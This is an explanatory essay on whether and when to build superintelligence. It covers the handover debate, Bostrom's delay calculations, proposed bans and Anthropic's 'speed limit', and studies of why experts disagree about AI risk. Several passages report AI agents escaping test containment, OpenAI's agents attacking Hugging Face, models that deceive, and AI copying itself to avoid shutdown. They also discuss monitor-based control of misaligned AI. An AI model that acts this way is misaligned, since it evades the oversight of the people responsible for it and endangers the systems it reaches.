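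On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were anonymous. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

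Amodei replied on X the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always said it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thought this applied "word for word" to rule by AI. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he often favours automating. Even for particular tasks, he would limit some uses, including letting AI build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

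His distinction is sound, but one passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* falls between the two categories. Amodei suggested there, as one possibility among several, that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, using a judgement ultimately derived from human values. AI systems that decided what people receive would be governing them, which a self-driving car does not do.

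Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, and reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed handoverism. Amodei's stated position is clear, but anonymous reports cannot establish how many of his staff share it.

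Altman had already told the *New York Times* on 18 November that people could lose control by accident as well as by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed over the risks and safeguards. On 30 November the two men published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added on X that the limits could rise as safety measures improved and "as human capabilities grow". OpenAI reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than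 surrender humanity's control over its future.

OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Perplexity is precise and easy to measure, but trial-and-error training can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would therefore use other tests too.

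Amodei and Altman both say that people should govern, but it is harder to say how people could oversee machines whose work they no longer understand. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, would use trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz thinks this amounts to improving today's methods and hoping for the best, and notes that Barak expects the present course to fail. Mowshowitz thinks the only way to avoid handing control to AI, without doing something at least as bad, is not to build superintelligent AI.

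Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman acknowledges that, to keep people in control, companies would have to deal with competitive pressure. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" described that pressure in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that opposing a handover is easy in principle, but that for decades the organisations that did best were those that bet on machines, and that they ended up giving more of themselves to the technology, whatever their original goals.

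## Whether to build it, slow it down or ban it

Never building superintelligence might keep people in control, but it would also mean giving up the possible benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might prevent most of those deaths. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom calculates how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for that benefit.

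### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom starts from an average of 40 more years of life for people alive today. He assumes that superintelligent medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

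(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

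These limits compare launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the delay that gives existing people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the result is zero or negative, they do best to launch at once. The table applies the formula with Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years.

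| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The formula weighs the risk removed by another year of safety work against the deaths during that year. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the next year's work removes about five percentage points, while 2.5% of people die waiting. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, another year removes only about two points, which is roughly the share of people who die in that time, so further delay is no longer worthwhile. Very slow safety progress usually favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also shortens the wait because the work is soon done.

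The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of one in 40 would kill about 205 million people in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. At that lower rate, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait 20 years instead of nine, until the risk reaches about 6%. The best delay would be somewhat shorter than 20 years, since the people waiting would be more likely to die each year as they aged. The 97% limit depends only on life expectancy, so it does not change.

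Bostrom also considers what happens if safety work progresses unevenly. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have a finished system, because they can then test it and use it in their research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a long slowdown. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a pause is most valuable after the system is built but before it is fully deployed. In most of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some, people should also hurry to build the system.

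That advice assumes that developers could contain a finished superintelligence while they studied it. Developers did not contain the far weaker AI agents that reached outside systems during tests in 2026. Bostrom does allow for tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. The best plan is then to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of setting a date in advance.

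The best date to launch superintelligence also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85, ill or very poor has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom concludes that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier than his basic model recommends.

### The people the model leaves out

Bostrom's best-known earlier argument, by contrast, supports delay when it reduces existential risk. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live, including people in distant galaxies. Such a future could last billions of years, so losing it would be far worse than reaching it late. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of a billion years is ten million. He also recognised in that paper that speed matters more to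 someone who counts only existing people, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

Even modest concern for future people changes the 2026 result. Suppose that 100 future people will each live 80 years for every person now alive, unless humanity dies out first. That is about 6,000 years of births at today's rate. If these people would live equally long with or without superintelligence, launching it now is better than never launching it only if the risk of extinction is below 14%, rather than 97%. With 1,000 future people for each living person, the limit is 1.7%.

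In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis before one that considers future generations. He fears that policymakers will take it as advice, while Bostrom can always say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

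Häggström also thinks the model is wrong about what living people want. It counts their years of well-being, but most people care about other things, including what happens after they die. He expects the average person would turn down a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030. He would therefore require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built a superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

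Bostrom has answered critics who raised similar points. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, but that it could be part of a more complicated view and was worth studying separately. He added that, in practice, voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. He also argued that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake.

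The first reply is a fair defence of a philosophical exercise. The second is weaker, since people who spend little on the distant future may still care a great deal about whether humanity has one. Neither reply deals with consent, because a few companies or governments would be deciding for everyone, unlike a patient who decides whether to have risky surgery.

Bostrom's case for moving quickly would fail if future generations counted for much. It would also weaken if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. In one of his examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most people now alive could expect to live that long.

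### A treaty ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops every country from building superintelligence. In their book they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

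The limit on chips would not work for long without the limit on research. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10²³ operations in a year of training at realistic efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so eight chips would need about 200 years to train it. But if training methods tripled in efficiency every year, then after seven years eight chips could train an equally capable model in about a month.

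The treaty would have no end date. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest using genetic engineering to create people intelligent enough to build it safely. That could take a very long time because embryo selection is slow. Supporters of a ban concede that it would mean giving up useful technology and ending the American lead in AI, and that an authority strong enough to enforce it could become oppressive. They think those dangers are smaller than the danger of superintelligence.

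Yudkowsky and Soares's demand for a ban depends much more on their near-certainty of disaster than on unusual ethical views. If the risk is 99%, Bostrom's simple comparison also favours never launching a superintelligence. If safety work then reduced the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay under his formula would be about 16 years. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to drop their demand if they came to believe researchers could reliably align a superintelligence on the first attempt.

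### Conditions for going on

Bengio would let development continue if developers met certain conditions. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), he, Hinton and others proposed requiring developers of powerful systems to show that their plans keep the risk acceptably low, much as makers of medicines and aircraft must. They said governments should be ready to license development and to halt it if dangerous abilities appear. They also asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

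In October 2025, Bengio went further and backed a prohibition on superintelligence itself until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The requirement for public support resembles Häggström's demand for consent. Scientific agreement could be very hard to reach, because Yudkowsky and LeCun are unlikely to accept the same evidence. But Bengio regards safe design as a solvable research problem, and he founded LawZero to work on it. If he decided it was unsolvable, his conditions would amount to a permanent ban.

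Christiano wants developers to slow down now. In a 2023 essay on company safety policies, before he considered a pause urgent, he wrote that a lasting global pause with limits on hardware would reduce risk more than good company policies could. He also thought it would have serious drawbacks and be politically difficult, and he didn't want it to be the only option. Since then he has come to think it more likely than not that AI will keep accelerating its own development, which would soon leave much less time for the research he hopes will make AI safe. He would have much less reason for urgency if evidence showed that chip shortages or slow experiments would hold AI back anyway.

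### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei opposes a halt but has come to favour slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he cited AI's growing role in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could seize control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

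He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Like Bostrom, he thinks extra time is more useful when researchers have the right systems to study, but he would start slowing down earlier.

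His plan had three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They may need exemptions from competition law to do so.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* adds that Amodei suggested checkpoints at which a model with a certain level of ability could go no further without evidence of specific safety properties. He also insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chip exports and better protection against model theft.

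On 30 November, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress should require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace of development. The limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

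Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research. It has also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, and that the company had already told investors about it in October.

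The waiting period would delay superintelligence by less than Amodei says he wants. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They also found that longer waits add less delay per day of waiting, so a one-year delay would probably require companies to wait more than six months after each new model.

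In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would add 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whatever its rivals do.

Amodei's concern about China makes a longer delay difficult. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not slow down as well, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and a delay of one or two years would use up all of it. To gain the time he wants without losing the lead, he would need China's cooperation or export controls that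 widen the gap.

An agreement with China would not necessarily make Amodei support a pause, because he also values the benefits of AI and believes that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz asks why Amodei believes AI can be built safely and how he would find out if he were wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound every developer. No developer would fall behind under such a pause, so the answer would show how much Amodei's position depends on his confidence in safety.

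### The case against slowing down

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that it is a category error to think AI might decide to kill people, because AI is not alive and has no wants. Later that year, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that any slowdown would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". He and Bostrom both count the deaths that a delay would cause, but only Bostrom weighs them against the deaths that a launch might cause. If Andreessen accepted that a machine could be deadly without being alive, he would have to do the same, and in many cases waiting would then be the better choice under Bostrom's formula.

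LeCun thinks regulation should cover products that use AI but not research and development. In 2024 he compared worries about superintelligence to demanding rules in 1925 for aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers had to invent such aircraft before they could make them safe. He also said that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system more intelligent than a house cat. The mathematical and programming results of 2026 make that claim much harder to defend, at least for work that doesn't involve the physical world. His objection to early rules holds only if current systems can't lead to superintelligence, because otherwise engineers already have an early version of the technology.

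Other opponents distrust the people who would write and enforce the rules. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also argued that large companies can afford the lawyers that new rules require, so the rules would protect them from competition. LeCun has made similar accusations about the leading companies. The complaint is a good reason to watch who drafts a law and who gains from it, but it is not evidence about how dangerous the technology is. Someone who shares Le Pogam's distrust could still accept a limit that was simple to check and left officials little discretion.

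Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers never failing. They would rather strengthen defences, for example by using AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. This approach suits a technology that spreads slowly enough for defenders to adapt. The case for it would be much weaker if there were convincing evidence that a laboratory could suddenly produce a system no one could resist.

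Rivalry between countries gives governments a different reason to keep going. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A government that expects the winner to gain lasting dominance has a strong incentive to race, but only if it also expects to control what it builds. If the winner would lose control of its own machine, neither country gains by coming first, and both have a reason to agree on limits that each can verify.

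Bostrom, who favours a short pause at the right moment, also lists ways a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to secret military programmes or less careful countries. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when competitors catch up, though this also means it cannot last long.

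He also warns of a sudden jump when a pause ends. If a two-year pause stopped large training runs, but each year the stock of AI chips still grew 3.3-fold and training methods still became three times as efficient, developers would end the pause with nearly 100 times as much effective computing power. They could use it all at once, without having learned from the intermediate systems they would otherwise have built. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would reduce this danger by also restricting chips and research, but it would need much more intrusive policing than a pause in training.

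## Why informed people still disagree

Andreessen and Yudkowsky want opposite policies, and both have had years to read the other side's arguments. Researchers have tried to find out why such disagreements last by paying opponents to argue for weeks, asking experts what they have read, and analyzing recorded arguments premise by premise.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in FRI's 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy,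 which funded the project, suggested some of them.

The participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. "Existential catastrophe" included extinction and a collapse that kept either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

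The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the policy response to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Persuasion therefore accounts for only part of the five-point drop. The strict definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap between the groups. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

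Each camp could list most of the other's best arguments, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out a notable view held by some of the concerned, that survival, rather than extinction, would require many things to go right. Opponents who work together on other subjects don't reliably converge either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

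FRI also asked the participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. A good crux has an uncertain answer that matters to the person's forecast. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will demonstrate by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If such a demonstration would raise their estimate to 28%, and the lack of one would lower it to about 16%, the question is a fairly strong crux by the project's standards. The table gives group medians for six of the questions, where "risk" means the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

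| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
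| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction advance | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The question about METR was among the most effective at reducing disagreement between opponents. FRI calculated its effect from pairs of individuals, not the group medians in the table. For the median pair, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

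Disagreement persists partly because people who think the risk is very low can't consistently expect to raise their estimate much. Someone who puts it at 0.1%, for example, can see at most a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People may also interpret the same event differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a system that resists a powerful government's attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that technically met the question's wording. Similarly, in 2026, Christiano and LeCun drew opposite lessons from the attack on Hugging Face.

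People are also poor at predicting what will change their minds. In 2023, neither group expected to change its estimate much if AI solved new mathematical problems. Three years later, such results were one of Christiano's main reasons for being more alarmed.

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether the people it trusted would change their minds. This can be sensible, because careful people who change their minds probably have new evidence. But it also means that a camp may wait for its own experts to change their views and largely ignore the other camp's experts.

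The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (the concerned group put the chance at 88%, the sceptics at 90%). They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They disagreed mostly about what would happen after machines outperformed people at mental work. Sceptics expected physical tasks, a long tail of jobs that still needed humans, and society's own precautions to hold AI back.

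The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so its results cannot show how common either view is. Participants also considered one crux at a time, so the results cannot show how far several surprises together would move people. Past accuracy does not favor either camp so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025.

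### Whether sceptics have read the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. Most were academics. He asked how well they knew certain technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

Many respondents did not know the standard vocabulary of AI safety. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

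Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But with a correlation of −0.23, familiarity with it would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry could also lead people to read about AI safety, or a third factor, such as a person's job, could produce both the knowledge and the worry.

Job choice alone could produce much of the correlation. Safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered those questions. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. If the safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, they would create a correlation of roughly −0.17 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

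An experiment is a better test of cause. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, including a warning by Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed people's opinions, though a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment. Sceptics in the FRI project received a stronger one. They read a long series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, but their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. But FRI had chosen people who already doubted the danger, so the same reading might have more effect on someone who had never considered it.

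The survey also shows how loosely the word "sceptic" is used. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. They may think others exaggerate a danger that still deserves work.

### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points where arguments diverge. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which cover April 2018 to March 2026. They released the first version in December 2025 and a revised one in September 2026.

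The models broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. Then they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that could not both be true. A "root" disagreement is one that would remain if the others were settled.

The corpus had 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Of the 9,182 pairs the models compared, 82% had contradictory conclusions. The table compares the share of each kind of premise in these arguments with its share of the root disagreements.

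| Kind of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI's abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual improvement and thinks a person's own AI assistant could block manipulation by other systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that a spam filter can fail many times and still be useful, but nobody recovers from extinction. He thinks keeping a superintelligence safe permanently would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century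 or more.

One host chose the guests, and the reasons they gave on air may not be why they hold their views. The models had to infer many premises, including 42.5% of those about values. But two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. The results also agree with FRI's, which came from a different method.

Values matter less in this debate partly because almost everyone in it opposes extinction, but they matter more when people decide what to do, as in Bostrom's two papers on delay or the dispute between Sutton and Yudkowsky over AI successors to humanity. Disputes about values and definitions also seemed to matter more when Koçak and colleagues applied their method to AI companions, although the sample was too small to be sure.

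Koçak and colleagues think that research can narrow causal disputes and that forecasts will converge as evidence accumulates. The FRI results suggest this could take a long time, because the most important forecasts are about events well after 2030.

### Temperament

These studies describe what people disagree about more than why one person finds an argument convincing and another does not. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

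The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun is quite consistent with a difference in temperament. They know the same technology, but LeCun is cheerful about it and Hinton is gloomy. Temperament doesn't explain why Hinton changed his mind in 2023, though, unless his mood also darkened around the time language models improved. Amodei is also hard to explain this way, since he has both warned of disaster and written one of the most hopeful essays about AI.

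FRI noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails than the concerned participants, so they may have been more conscientious. But superforecasters earn that title through careful forecasting, which could explain the sceptics' diligence whatever they thought about AI. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. These personality differences are only impressions for now, and FRI has proposed further research on them.

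### Professional background

In Field's survey, respondents rated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. This fits the idea that people's work shapes their views, but someone who already thinks AI might kill everyone is also more likely to become a safety researcher.

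Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are the clearest example of experts with similar backgrounds who disagree. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in Toronto, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. Yet Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Final risk estimates within FRI's concerned group also ranged from 2.4% to 55%.

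How people reason may explain their disagreement better than their job titles do. The concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems. Field cites a similar distinction drawn by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach, which starts from faults in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which starts from thought experiments about very advanced systems. Even this distinction does not separate the three Turing Award winners, who all spent decades building and testing neural networks.

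### Financial interest

Each side accuses the other of being motivated by money. Andreessen has said that some people who warn about AI are executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. His own views fit his interests as an investor in AI companies.

Company heads are harder to interpret because they warn about the technology and also build it. Amodei's warnings could persuade investors that Anthropic's models are powerful, but they could also lead to laws that cost the company money. If he had reassured everyone, critics could have said he was protecting sales. Financial interest could explain either choice, so we can't infer from it why he chose to warn.

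People who accept a loss in order to speak give better evidence that they are sincere. Hinton left Google to talk freely about the risks, although at 75, after a successful career, he may not have given up much. Kokotajlo risked more. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them away. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

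Money also doesn't explain why FRI's sceptics stayed sceptical, since FRI paid participants by the hour regardless of their conclusions. Status might still matter. One commenter on FRI's summary argued that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Concerned people may therefore have more reason to resist changing their minds, although superforecasters also have a reputation for good judgement to protect.

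### Burden of proof

Sceptics often say that anyone who predicts a complete break with history must make the case for it. Fisher and Severini agree that people who believe AI will inevitably transform society need a strong argument. They recall the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

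The podcast study gives this explanation some support. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more fully. The difference is small, but longer arguments give critics more steps to doubt. A commenter on the FRI summary said the concerned may rely on long arguments because they are predicting something that has never happened, not because they prefer arguing that way. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

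History can support very different expectations, depending on which part of it people choose. FRI's sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents. Hanson based his forecast of much faster growth on the economic record, so he doesn't fit a simple division between people who trust history and people who trust theory.

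The burden of proof also depends on the decision being made. Someone can reasonably demand strong evidence before calling a catastrophe likely, and also demand strong evidence of safety before letting a company risk one. LeCun stresses the first demand and Bengio the second. Some of FRI's sceptics accepted both. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both risks were far too high.

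## Conferences and institutes that brought them together

Many of these opponents have argued with one another for decades. In the 1990s Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's singularity for the group's online magazine. His own was sceptical, Bostrom questioned whether a singularity would make the future unpredictable, and Vinge replied. Another member was the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. Bostrom later hired Sandberg at Oxford, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

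### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with supporters Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he meant to create superintelligence as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to safety.

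The institute's Singularity Summits brought the subject to the public. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as the founders of the conference, which first met at Stanford in May 2006. But Tyler Emerson, who then ran the institute, said in a correction printed in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* that a Stanford programme had organised the event and that the institute and Kurzweil's website were co-sponsors. He added that Thiel had joined partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him.

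Kurzweil, whose book had come out the year before the first Summit, spoke at all seven. Thiel supplied money and took an investor's interest in the subject. At the 2009 Summit in New York, he called the singularity the most important economic, political and technological question people have to answer. Two London hedge-fund managers told Forbes that they had flown in just for the weekend (*The Transhumanists*, 2009).

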